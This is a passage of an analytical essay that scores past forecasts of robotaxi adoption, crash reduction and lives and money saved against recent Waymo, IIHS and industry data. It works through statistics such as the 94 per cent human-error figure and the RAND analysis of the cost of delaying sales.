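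The IHS forecasts look more accurate when judged by miles driven instead of number of cars. By the estimate above, each Waymo car covers about 50,000 miles a year, more than four times as many as the average American vehicle. The 8,000 robotaxis of 2025 may therefore have driven as much as about 35,000 ordinary cars. Compared with that figure, the three forecasts were about 7, 17 and 29 times too high. This comparison is probably too generous to the 2018 edition, which already assumed that many of its million vehicles would be heavily used taxis.

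### Forecasts for 2030 and later

Several other forecasts are not yet due.

McKinsey wrote in *Automotive Revolution* (2016) that up to 15 per cent of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous, once companies and governments had resolved the technical and regulatory issues. Because the forecast depends on that condition and gives only an upper limit, low sales in 2030 would not strictly prove it wrong. Korosec gives worldwide vehicle sales of 82.9 million in 2015, and 15 per cent of a market of that size is about 12.4 million cars.

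Boston Consulting Group combined a survey of more than 1,500 American consumers with industry research in *Revolution in the Driver's Seat* (2015). It expected sales of about 12 million fully autonomous vehicles in 2035. In 2014, IHS had forecast 11.8 million for the same year. Both firms were working from much the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support to either forecast.

The boldest forecast came from *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), a report by James Arbib and Tony Seba of the think tank RethinkX. It predicted that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95 per cent of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving the technology. Arbib and Seba calculated that a ride in such a car would be several times cheaper per mile than owning one, and concluded that people would switch quickly. Robotaxis have not achieved that price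 advantage. The IEA reports that a robotaxi ride still costs more than an ordinary ride-hailing trip in both the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed, and that it is uncertain when robotaxis will compete with private cars on cost.

RethinkX's forecast is about passenger miles, so this calculation excludes miles driven without passengers. Driverless cars then account for about 0.004 per cent of passenger miles. To reach 95 per cent by the end of 2030, that share would have to grow more than tenfold every year.

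Academic researchers used more explicit models. Lavasani, Jin and Du (2016) applied the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads:

new buyers per year = (p + q × N ÷ M) × (M − N)

Here M is the number of people who will eventually buy, and N is the number who already have. The constant p measures how readily people buy without seeing others do so, and q measures how strongly existing owners influence everyone else. The researchers estimated these constants from the adoption of earlier technologies. Assuming that driverless cars would go on sale in 2025, they calculated that Americans would own about 8 million of them ten years later.

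At launch N is zero, so the formula reduces to p × M. With an eventual market of 80 million cars and a p of 0.001, people buy 80,000 cars in the first year. The model assumes that companies can supply as many cars as people want to buy. It has no term for a car that works in only 15 cities, or for a company that has to map and test each new area before it can sell rides there. The model also takes the launch date as given. Private buyers did not get a driverless car in 2025, so the ten years have arguably not started.

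Bansal and Kockelman (2017) asked 2,167 Americans what they would pay for various vehicle features, then simulated their purchases up to 2045. The simulated share of privately owned vehicles with Level 4 automation in that year ranged from 24.8 per cent to 87.2 per cent, depending on how quickly prices fell and willingness to pay rose. The high figure is 3.5 times the low one, a reasonable range for a forecast made 28 years ahead. Calculating the growth rate required to reach either share is impossible because the number of privately owned Level 4 vehicles is still close to zero.

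In 2016 IHS forecast sales of 21 million autonomous vehicles in 2035. The business is now part of S&P Global, and in 2023 S&P Global Mobility revised that view, forecasting sales of fewer than 800,000 robotaxis in 2035. It expected fewer than 6 per cent of new light vehicles to have any Level 4 function, counting cars that can only park themselves.

The next table shows how fast yearly sales would have to grow to meet each forecast, again treating the whole fleet of 8,000 as sales in 2025.

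| Forecast | Sales forecast | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey (2016) | up to 12.4 million in 2030 | up to 335% |
| IHS (2016) | 21 million in 2035 | 120% |
| Boston Consulting Group (2015) | 12 million in 2035 | 108% |
| IHS (2014) | 11.8 million in 2035 | 107% |
| IHS Markit (2018) | 33 million in 2040 | 74% |
| S&P Global Mobility (2023) | under 800,000 in 2035 | under 58% |

The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, so growth of 107 per cent is possible for a year, but sustaining that rate for ten years is much harder. In California, Waymo's busiest market, rides in September 2026 were 50 per cent higher than a year earlier.

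### Why adoption came late

The first launches came close to the forecast dates. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, a year after IHS had expected the first fleets and in time for Google's own target of 2020. Forecasters overestimated how large the first launches would be. IHS had expected several thousand autonomous vehicles in the United States in 2020, and Waymo had a few hundred, in one metropolitan area. Carmakers are used to launching a model in the tens of thousands once it works, but a driverless car that works in Phoenix may not work in a city with more rain, steeper streets or different rules, so each launch opened only a small part of the market.

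Carlson, who had defended the 2016 forecast, gave his own explanation in 2023. Technology companies had been the first to promote driverless cars heavily, and people assumed that the problem was mostly sensors and software, which could be developed fast. Executives and investors accepted this even though engineers told them that limited autonomy was already "a really, really hard problem". S&P Global Mobility adds that makers of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, took longer than planned to reach the cost and performance that carmakers wanted. In 2014 IHS had correctly named software reliability as a major risk, but its later increases to the forecast suggest that it underestimated this risk.

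Cruise shows that investment was weak evidence for adoption forecasts. IHS pointed to deals like General Motors' purchase of Cruise when it raised its forecast in 2016, and it cited General Motors' announcements in 2018. Cruise began carrying the public in San Francisco in 2022 and by 2023 was expanding to its seventh city. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise halted its services across the country. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, which produced almost no driverless cars. In December 2024 it announced that it would stop funding the business and move the technology into driver assistance.

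The surviving companies mostly chose taxis over private cars, largely because of cost. S&P Global Mobility found that carmakers did not expect enough private buyers to pay an extra five-figure sum for Level 4 equipment. IHS had assumed an extra sum of at most $10,000 in 2025. A taxi company can spread the cost over 20 or more hours of driving a day, and it saves the driver's pay, which the IEA puts at over half the cost of an ordinary taxi service. It can also keep its cars inside areas it has mapped and tested, whereas a private owner expects to drive anywhere. This shift affects how forecasts should be read. Surveys of what buyers would pay for a driverless car, for instance, are little help in predicting a market in which almost nobody can buy one.

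Growth has picked up since 2024 partly because costs have fallen. Each of Waymo's converted Jaguars carried 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000. The company has since reduced the number of sensors and cut the cost of a vehicle to about $70,000, while Baidu says it can make one for under $30,000. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in 2026, partly to buy more vehicles.

### How many years late

If growth is roughly exponential, it is natural to measure the remaining distance in doublings:

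doublings = log₂(600,000 ÷ 8,000) ≈ 6.2

The lag then depends on how long each doubling takes. Waymo's fleet grew from about 300 cars in October 2020 to about 4,000 in October 2026, doubling about every 19 months. The world's fleet took a little less than a year to double in 2025. WeRide's robotaxi fleet grew by 26 per cent in one quarter of 2026, a rate that would double it in nine months. The table shows when the world's fleet would reach each of IHS's figures at these three rates, counting from the end of 2025.

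| Time to double | 230,000 | 600,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 12 months | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 19 months | 2033 | 2035 | 2037 |

For the 2016 forecast of 600,000, the lag would be about five years at the fastest of these speeds, six at the middle one and ten at the slowest. The same error can correctly be described as a factor of 75 or as a delay of five to ten years. The delay sounds much less serious, but it is only a projection. It assumes that the fleet keeps growing at the same speed until it is 75 times larger, and that no other large operator closes as Cruise did. It also counts cars in use, whereas IHS had forecast sales. If the fleet doubles every year, only about half of it is new, so sales would not reach 600,000 a year until about 2033.

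## Scoring the forecasts of fewer crashes per mile

Forecasts of crashes per mile had less room for error than forecasts of adoption, but the two best-known estimates are far apart. In 2015 McKinsey wrote that driverless cars could cut accidents by up to 90 per cent. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) concluded in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* that they might prevent only about a third of crashes. Neither estimate is for a particular year, but robotaxis have now covered enough miles to test both.

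### From 94 per cent to 90 per cent

McKinsey did not explain how it arrived at 90 per cent. It thought driver assistance and driverless cars could move car crashes from second to ninth among the deadliest kinds of accident in the United States by mid-century.

McKinsey's figure most likely came from a statistic about human error. In February 2015 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that drivers were the "critical reason" for 94 per cent of crashes. Assuming that a machine would remove nearly all driver error gives a figure close to McKinsey's. No document proves the link, however, and similar numbers had circulated for decades. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, traced them to an American study of 1979, which found that human error was a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93 per cent of crashes, and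 a British study of 1980, which put the figure at 95 per cent.

The 94 per cent figure comes from a survey described in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015). Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, and normally chose one critical reason for each. They chose the driver in 94 per cent of cases, the vehicle in 2 per cent and the environment in 2 per cent, and could not tell in the rest. The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and NHTSA warned that it is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

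Suppose someone drives a little too fast round an unlit bend on a wet road and brakes too late. An investigator might record the late braking as the critical reason, although a street lamp could have prevented the crash. We therefore can't infer much from the percentage about how many crashes better roads would prevent.

It tells us even less about machines. The reduction a forecaster needs is:

crashes avoided = share due to driver error × share of those the machine avoids − new crashes the machine causes

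If 94 per cent of crashes are attributed to drivers, driverless cars would have to avoid 96 per cent of those crashes and cause none of their own to cut the total by 90 per cent. The survey included no driverless cars, so it has no evidence on either point. Human drivers would also still be on the road for many years, and they can hit a driverless car that is not at fault.

The safety benefit also depends on which kinds of error driverless cars avoid. Of the crashes attributed to drivers, NHTSA classed 41 per cent as recognition failures, such as inattention, and 33 per cent as bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. A driverless car does not get distracted, but it might still drive too fast if its passengers wanted to arrive sooner and its designers allowed it.

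NHTSA's warning was soon overlooked, even on the agency's own website, which stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" in a section on the safety potential of automated vehicles. In 2018 the OECD's International Transport Forum called the idea that automation would remove these crashes "untested", according to ETSC's *OECD report on automation challenges belief* (2018). In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, called for NHTSA to drop the statistic. She argued that it relieved road builders, carmakers and the government of responsibility, and NHTSA promised to change the wording, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*.

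### The forecast of one-third

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers. They used the same survey but recorded every driver-related factor in a crash instead of only the last one.

| Factor | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other factor | distraction, blocked view | 23% |
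| Incapacitation | alcohol, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | speeding, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | wrong evasive manoeuvre | 23% |
| Predicting | misjudging a gap in traffic | 17% |

The last three shares overlap, since one crash can involve both speeding and a misjudged gap.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road was driverless. They assumed that these vehicles would see perfectly, never malfunction and never be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise take the same risks as people. Such cars would avoid the crashes in the first two rows, which make up 33 per cent of the total. To prevent the other 67 per cent, designers would have to put safety before the rider's preferences whenever the two conflicted, for example by making the car keep to the speed limit.

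IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) illustrates the point with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had trouble identifying her at first. Once it did, it failed to predict that she would cross the road, and then did not make the right evasive manoeuvre.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, objected that the study wrongly assumed limits on what automated cars could prevent. Cicchino replied that the study was meant to show what would happen if designers ignored the harder errors. Both statements appear in Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds*, whose headline omits that condition. The one-third forecast is fair only for cars that drive like people with perfect eyesight.

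### What Waymo's cars did

Waymo is the only large operator that publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, so almost everything known about driverless crash rates concerns Waymo. The data it released in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles through June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

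| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo also says that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That number and the unrounded reduction of 82.12 per cent are enough to recover the two counts behind it:

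expected crashes = 841 ÷ 0.8212 ≈ 1,024

actual crashes = 1,024 − 841 = 183

The 841 is the difference between the 183 crashes that happened and the estimated 1,024 that would have happened otherwise, so it depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. The same method gives an estimate of 58 serious-injury crashes, compared with 3 that happened. With so few crashes, chance noticeably affects the result. If the human rate is right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in serious-injury crashes runs from about 85 to 99 per cent.

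The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404. In single-vehicle crashes, the figures were 2 and 72. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

Waymo chose its own method, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 crash records that companies had filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that took place off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736 with a usable description, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or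 "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Those 64 crashes took place over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. This is close to Waymo's own result, although Teoh and colleagues used a different method and an earlier period. Their analysis was independent, but the crash descriptions and mileage came from Waymo.

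In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate. This is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate. Waymo's newer data cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80 per cent while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and the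 service has spread to new cities.

Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. These reductions are larger than those in police-reportable crashes, probably because a liability claim usually depends on who was at fault, and Waymo's cars are often the ones hit. In the IIHS sample, another vehicle struck them from behind in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

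### How the human rate changes the result

Waymo's crash count is fairly certain. The human rate requires more judgement, and each choice can move the result by several percentage points.

Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that drivers do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to police. Counting the unreported crashes multiplies the human injury rate by 1 ÷ 0.68, or 1.47, which raises Waymo's reduction from 74 per cent to 82 per cent. Omitting this correction would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report every alleged injury, but the 32 per cent is a national estimate and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so it may understate those reductions.

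Road type is easier to adjust for. Motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, so Waymo and IIHS removed motorways from the human data.

The overall reduction depends partly on the mix of cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar everywhere, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore accounts for 54 per cent of the crashes expected at human rates, though only 30 per cent of Waymo's miles. In the other four areas combined, the reduction is 73 per cent. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes as well lowers it to 60 per cent, which is still large.

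San Francisco is also where Waymo and IIHS disagree most. It is Waymo's best city for police-reported injuries after its adjustments, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. In the IIHS study, it had the smallest reduction of the three cities with more than a million miles, at 35 per cent, though that figure includes crashes without injuries. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the low figure may reflect inconsistencies in what gets reported to the police. In the IIHS data, injury crashes made up 53 per cent of police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area, compared with 44 per cent in Los Angeles, where the same reporting threshold applies. This suggests that more of San Francisco's minor crashes go unrecorded, which would make its human drivers look safer than they are.

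For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a 76 per cent reduction in San Francisco, based on only five Waymo crashes. It put the injury crash rate for human drivers there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's comparison rate is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, and much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts tend to have more crashes. Waymo's method more closely matches the streets its cars use, but IIHS's is simpler and leaves less room for modelling choices.

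Empty cars raise another problem, because their crashes put fewer people at risk of injury. The car was empty in 31 of IIHS's 64 Waymo crashes. Jang compared the share of crashes that caused an injury for all driverless operators combined with the share for human drivers, and found that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82 per cent.

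A stricter test counts only the miles Waymo drove with a rider. If 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles everywhere had no rider, as in California in the third quarter of 2026, it would have had about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, 66 per cent below the human rate.

More driving could also cancel part of the benefit. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80 per cent to cause a net rise in crashes. The true threshold is higher if its rides replace car journeys, because its cars could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a ride that replaces a walk or a bus journey prevents no car crashes, so even its first mile can add to total crashes.

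Some critics think the average human driver is the wrong standard. Goodall (2021) points out that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that merely matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the change from today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The nearest available test is the insurance study, which also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Those newer cars have better safety features, but their drivers presumably still included some who were drunk.

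### Which forecast came closer

McKinsey's "up to 90 per cent" sets only an upper limit, but many readers took it as a prediction of 90 per cent, and it can be scored that way. The IIHS forecast can also be scored without its condition, as readers of its headline understood it.

The table gives log errors in two ways. One uses the crashes avoided, and the other uses the crashes that remain.

| Outcome | 90%, avoided | One-third, avoided | 90%, remaining | One-third, remaining |
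|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, 68% fewer (IIHS) | 0.12 | −0.31 | −0.51 | 0.32 |
| Injury crashes, 82% fewer (Waymo) | 0.04 | −0.40 | −0.26 | 0.57 |

The 90 per cent forecast comes closer in three of the four comparisons. For police-reportable crashes, the ranking depends on the method. The forecast implied that 10 crashes out of every 100 would remain, but the actual figure was 32, more than three times as many. Crashes avoided are the better measure for a benefit forecast, because the forecaster multiplies them by miles driven and the cost of a crash. By that measure, the 90 per cent forecast was too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, an error far smaller than those in the adoption forecasts.

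Forecasters who relied on the 94 per cent statistic to predict 90 per cent got close partly by luck, because the statistic did not show that a machine could avoid the crashes it counted. The IIHS study better explained why a car might succeed or fail. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, so they do not meet the condition for the low forecast. Their largest reductions are in single-vehicle and intersection crashes, many of which speeding and illegal manoeuvres would be expected to cause.

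Both forecasts also covered more than Waymo's present service. IIHS assumed that every car was driverless, and McKinsey was writing about crashes across the country. Waymo's cars share the road with people who run into them, so their results might improve as fewer humans drive. But the results might get worse on rural roads or in snow, which is rare in all five of Waymo's areas.

### What the miles do not yet show

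The biggest gap concerns deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has no deaths at all, the distance needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than this is:

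miles = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and has since passed 275 million. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that rate to be estimated to within 20 per cent. At roughly 53 million miles a quarter, the pace estimated above for the third quarter of 2026, Waymo would need about 40 more years to drive that far, though a growing fleet would take less time.

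Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. A rough estimate from IIHS data is that human drivers on comparable streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo could show a statistically significant improvement only if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash. Any fatal crashes would be among its three crashes in the category "serious injury or worse," except those for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

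In the meantime, Waymo has offered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and putting its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a simulation cannot include failures nobody has thought of.

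Waymo's published comparison still covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few motorway miles, and it withdrew from motorways in May 2026. Crashes at motorway speed can be much more severe, so a good record in cities is not enough to judge the forecasts.

Other companies' safety is largely unknown. They have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS found 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but without a mileage figure, that count could reflect either a good or a bad record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that crash counts depend on how much and where a system drives as well as how it behaves.

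Jang partly avoided this problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, human drivers are on average as likely to hit the other vehicle as to be hit. Driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Excluding the dominant operator, the ratio was about one to seven, though with so few crashes it could plausibly be as high as one to two. This suggests that other companies' cars also seldom run into the vehicle in front, but the ratio doesn't measure how often they crash.

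Robotaxi data also can't show how safe a privately owned driverless car would be, because its owner might skip repairs or take it out in a snowstorm.

Crash statistics also miss harms that involve no collision. Waymo counts a crash if another car hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, but if the robotaxi blocks an ambulance for five minutes without a collision, the delay appears in neither Waymo's figures nor IIHS's, even if the patient dies. Measuring that harm would require emergency services' records of how often and for how long robotaxis delayed them, and the same records for human drivers.

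## Scoring the forecasts of lives and money saved on the roads

However safe driverless cars are per mile, they save few lives nationally if hardly anyone rides in them. To get a national total, a forecaster multiplies the safety gain by the share of driving it applies to, and allows for any extra travel:

lives saved = D × s × [1 − (1 + g) × (1 − r)]

Here D is the number of deaths expected without the technology, s is the share of existing driving that moves to driverless cars, r is the reduction in deaths per mile, and g is the extra distance those cars cover. In 2025, 36,640 people died on American roads, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). If driverless cars had taken over 10 per cent of the driving and cut the death rate by 80 per cent, they would have saved about 2,900 of those lives, or 2,800 if they had also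 driven 20 per cent further than the cars they replaced.

### A total that has come due

*Disruptive technologies* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2013) estimated that autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles could be worth $200 billion to $1.9 trillion a year worldwide by 2025, and could save 30,000 to 150,000 lives a year. The institute described this as potential impact, but the estimate can still be scored because it is tied to 2025 and so depends on how many of these vehicles exist in that year.

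Even if each of the world's roughly 8,000 robotaxis had driven 50,000 miles in 2025, the fleet would have covered only 400 million miles. Human drivers on comparable American city streets would have had about nine fatal crashes over that distance, so robotaxis could have saved about nine lives if they had never been in a fatal crash. The low end of the institute's range was more than 3,000 times too high, a log error of 3.5. The low end of the money range was just as unrealistic, because it required each robotaxi to produce $25 million of benefit in a year.

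The term "near-autonomous" could arguably include cars with driver assistance. There are hundreds of millions of these cars, and automatic braking has certainly saved some lives. Counting driver assistance would bring the outcome much closer to the forecast, but it would credit the institute for a simpler technology than the self-driving cars and trucks at the centre of its estimate.

### Totals that depend on adoption

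In their 2013 study for the Eno Center for Transportation, Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman gave totals for three levels of adoption, without dates. Applying the formula above to their starting figure of roughly 32,400 deaths a year gives results close to theirs.

| Driverless share | Fewer crashes per vehicle | Extra travel per vehicle | Lives saved by the formula | Lives saved according to Eno |
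|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 75% | 15% | 11,500 | 9,600 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 25,900 | 21,700 |

Eno's totals are about one-sixth lower throughout, mainly because a driverless car cannot help everyone on the road equally. Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that pedestrians and cyclists would get half the safety benefit, since only one of the two parties in the crash has the technology. They gave motorcyclists a quarter, because about half of fatal motorcycle crashes involve no other vehicle. These discounts matter a good deal because pedestrians and cyclists made up 21 per cent of American road deaths in 2025 and motorcyclists another 16 per cent, according to *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP.

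The money totals depend on what the forecaster counts. At 90 per cent adoption, Eno valued the avoided crashes at $109.7 billion a year in economic costs, or $355.4 billion if pain, suffering and the value people place on staying alive were included. Savings on congestion and parking raised these totals to $201 billion and $447 billion. At 10 per cent adoption, the economic total was $25.5 billion, about two-thirds of it from less congestion. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the study (2015) gives the same numbers of lives saved but puts parking savings at 90 per cent adoption at $16.3 billion, compared with $28.7 billion in Eno's original.

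Slow adoption does not refute any of these totals, because driverless cars are still far below even the lowest share in the table. But Fagnant and Kockelman's separate suggestion of a mass market by 2022 or 2025 was wrong.

Eno assumed that the first driverless cars would have 50 per cent fewer crashes. That was cautious, since Waymo's have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. But Eno was too optimistic about how much the cars would drive empty. It cited a simulation in which shared driverless cars covered 10 to 13 per cent of their distance with nobody on board, whereas the share for Waymo in California has reached nearly half.

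McKinsey's forecast of savings of "up to $190 billion" a year by about mid-century, out of $212 billion in crash costs, is even harder to refute. If every car in the country matched Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, and costs fell in proportion, the saving would be $174 billion, only 8 per cent less. That would be a good result for a forecast of potential, but it doesn't show when Americans might receive any of the money. A planner who budgeted for even a tenth of the $190 billion in 2026 would have been wrong, but McKinsey had not predicted that much so soon.

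McKinsey also estimated that commuters worldwide might save a billion hours every day. Foley & Lardner's *Autonomous Driving Means Big Bucks for Everyone* (2015), a law firm's summary, reported more than a billion hours but didn't specify that this was per day. A reader who assumed the figure was annual would understate the forecast by a factor of 365.

### Three British editions

The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the British car industry's trade body, has published three forecasts of how connected and automated vehicles would benefit the country. A connected car exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or the internet. The consultancy KPMG prepared the 2015 edition, and the 2019 edition draws on forecasts by Frost & Sullivan.

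| | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | £51 billion by 2030 | £62 billion by 2030 | £66 billion by 2040 |
| Lives saved | over 2,500 in 2014–2030 | 3,900 in 2019–2030 | 3,900 in 2023–2040 |
| Lives saved per year, on average | about 150 | 325 | about 220 |
| Serious accidents prevented | over 25,000 | 47,000 | 60,000 |
| Extra jobs | 320,000 | 420,000 | 342,000 |

The forecast benefit shrank between 2019 and 2023, although the headline figures did not show it. The number of lives saved stayed at exactly 3,900 and the yearly financial benefit rose slightly, but the target year moved back by ten years. Spreading 3,900 lives over 18 years instead of 12 lowers the yearly average by a third. The financial benefit also fell in real terms if each edition used the prices of its own year, because British prices rose by about a fifth in between.

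The change from 2015 to 2019 is odder, because the expected benefit in 2030 rose by £11 billion even though the forecasts for automation became much less optimistic. KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) forecast that 81 per cent of the cars built in Britain in 2025 would have Level 3 systems and another 4 per cent would have Level 4 or 5. For the same year, SMMT's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) forecast that only 12 per cent of newly registered cars would have Level 3 and 6 per cent would have Level 4. Britain exports and imports many cars, so production and registrations differ, but that can hardly explain a fall from 81 to 12 per cent. The expected share of Level 4 and 5 cars in 2030 also fell, from 25 to 17 per cent.

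Part of the explanation is that most of the money never depended on cars driving themselves. The largest item in KPMG's total, £20 billion, was the value of time people could use better because their cars were connected. More efficient journeys added £15 billion. Safety added £2 billion, or 4 per cent, and KPMG subtracted £11 billion for costs such as road maintenance. In the 2019 edition, the technologies that would save the 3,900 lives also included driver assistance that was already on sale.

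Even the lower figures for Levels 3 and 4 in 2025 were too high, since almost no such cars were on sale. SMMT's forecast that 13 per cent of new British cars would have Level 2 systems in 2025 was probably too low, since about half of new cars worldwide had them that year. It is too early to score the totals for 2030, but reaching them would now require a very fast recovery or a large contribution from driver assistance and connectivity.

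SMMT's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) called for new legislation before the next election, and SMMT described the benefits as "highly dependent" on government action. The latest forecast therefore depends on action that SMMT itself was asking for. That is a reason to look at the yearly averages before accepting the totals, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

Press coverage greatly exaggerated KPMG's safety forecast. The Engineer's *Connected and autonomous vehicles to deliver £51bn to UK economy* (2015) reported that the cars would prevent more than 25,000 serious accidents a year by 2030. KPMG's figure was the total for 2014 to 2030, an average of about 1,500 a year.

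### The cost of waiting for perfect cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND asked how safe driverless cars should be before people could buy them. They used a model to compare allowing sales once the cars were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of cases in detail. In the early case, driverless cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They account for 80 per cent of miles driven after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late case, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They reach 80 per cent of miles sooner, after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

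Selling the cars early saves more lives in the model for two reasons. Replacing the country's cars takes decades, so an early start means more people are using the technology when it becomes very safe. The model also assumes that the cars improve faster when they drive more miles. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and the abstract of RAND's *The Enemy of Good* reports that waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run. At best, it led to about as many as selling early.

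No company had a driverless car to sell to the public in 2020, and none does now. The figure of 1.1 million lives saved is therefore out of date as a forecast, although Kalra and Groves presented it as one scenario among hundreds. The two cases are 20 years and 520,000 lives apart, which works out to about 26,000 lives lost by 2070 for each year of delay. That is only a rough guide, because the cases also differ in how fast people adopt the cars.

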